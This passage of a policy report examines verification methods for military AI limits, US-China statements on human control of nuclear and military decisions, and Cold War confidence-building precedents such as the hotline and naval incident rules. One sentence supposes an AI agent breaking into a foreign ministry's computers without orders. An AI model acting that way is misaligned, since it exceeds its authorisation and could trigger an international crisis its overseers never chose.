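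Neither method would help much with autonomous weapons, because a drone can recognise a target with a small, cheap chip. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann proposes checking how such weapons were used instead of what their software could do. Armed forces would keep secure records of each attack, including the sensor images and the operator's commands. They would promptly give a treaty organisation a hash of each record, a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing about its contents. If another country later alleged a violation, investigators could ask for the record and recompute the code, which would be different if the record had been altered.

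These records could show that nobody had approved a particular attack, but not whether an officer who pressed the button had thought about it. An army could also fail to record some attacks. Many armed forces already store video from their drones, but no treaty organisation exists to receive the codes.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computing power | Large undeclared data centres | What the chips are doing; small or efficient projects | National export controls, no international register |
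| Guarantees built into chips | Forbidden training or use on registered chips | Unregistered chips; a few compromised devices | Some components, no complete system |
| Sealed records of attacks | Attacks without human approval; altered records | Attacks nobody recorded; careless approval | Drone video exists, no treaty organisation |

These proposals weaken the claim that nobody can verify limits on AI, but they cover only part of the problem. They work least well for decision-support software because it runs on modest hardware. A record of its use would also reveal how an army chooses its targets, so a government would be unlikely to share it with a rival.

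### What governments have promised about human control

Because verification is so undeveloped, the United States and China have mostly made statements, which differ in what they cover and in whether they were put in writing.

| Date | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Written summaries from both governments | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US law | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards |
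| September 2026 | Written statements from both governments | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Oral account by a US official | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese summary made the same point. The two presidents did not sign an agreement, define human control or provide for verification. The statement concerns the decision itself and does not mention AI that assesses a missile warning or drafts advice for a president.

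The following month, Congress included section 1638 in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, stating as US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Its examples are the way weapons function, the validation of orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". A statement of policy is weaker than an explicit prohibition, but a president would find it harder to discard than a line in a summit summary. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was broader in one respect, because it committed to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. However, a later administration could replace it.

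Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue, with its next session in November, and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. It adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The American fact sheet, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical on AI but uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Neither passage on AI mentions human control or limits on weapons, or defines an AI incident.

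As late as November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

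No written statement released after the talks contains Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions or attribute the position to Trump. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

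The broader of Bessent's two versions could require a person to take part in every drone strike. The narrower one would allow a general to order an offensive and leave software to choose every target, because a human would have been involved in the launch. Until the governments publish a text, the best evidence of a joint position on human control is the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

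### Hotlines and rules for incidents

The superpowers also made agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings without limiting their arsenals. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in translation. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help the USS *Liberty*, an American ship that Israel had attacked by mistake.

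The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with dangerous behaviour between American and Soviet warships. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Naval officers from both countries met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could sail.

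It could not prevent deliberate clashes either. In February 1988, Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea. But the crews knew what had happened, and the two governments could argue about it without wondering whether it was an accident.

The agreements on the hotline and on naval conduct at sea needed no inspectors. A government that wants to prevent a war gains almost nothing by ignoring a hotline, and the crew of the other ship sees any violation at sea. A government could gain a great deal by breaking a limit on missiles or powerful AI, so such a limit needs verification.

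Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits. A direct channel between governments is the easiest nuclear tool to adapt for AI. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign ministry's computers without orders, its government could say so before investigators conclude that the attack was official. The other government might not believe the message, and sending it would reveal a weakness. China has also left such calls unanswered. Its defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A useful AI channel would need staff on duty at all times, a way to prove that messages were genuine, and an agreed list of incidents to report.

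Two navies could also agree on rules for encounters between drones, requiring uncrewed boats to keep a minimum distance from other ships, show identifying lights and never approach in attack formation. Each side could check this with radar and cameras, without seeing the other's software. In the earlier example of two drone fleets that kept outnumbering each other, a limit on how many boats could gather in the strait would have stopped the escalation, and both navies could have checked it by counting the boats. The navies could also agree to announce large drone exercises in advance, as the superpowers agreed in 1988 to announce long-range missile tests at least a day ahead. This too would be easy to check.

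A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is less secure than a verifiable agreement because it relies on leaders' reluctance to give up the decision. Limits on autonomous weapons or powerful models would require much more checking than governments can do now.

However, only limits can remove a dangerous capability. A hotline would not have eliminated the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, and an incident channel would not slow a race to build superintelligence. Governments may be reluctant to accept limits while they think they can win the race. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States and the Soviet Union had the hotline for nine years before they agreed to any limit on their missiles.
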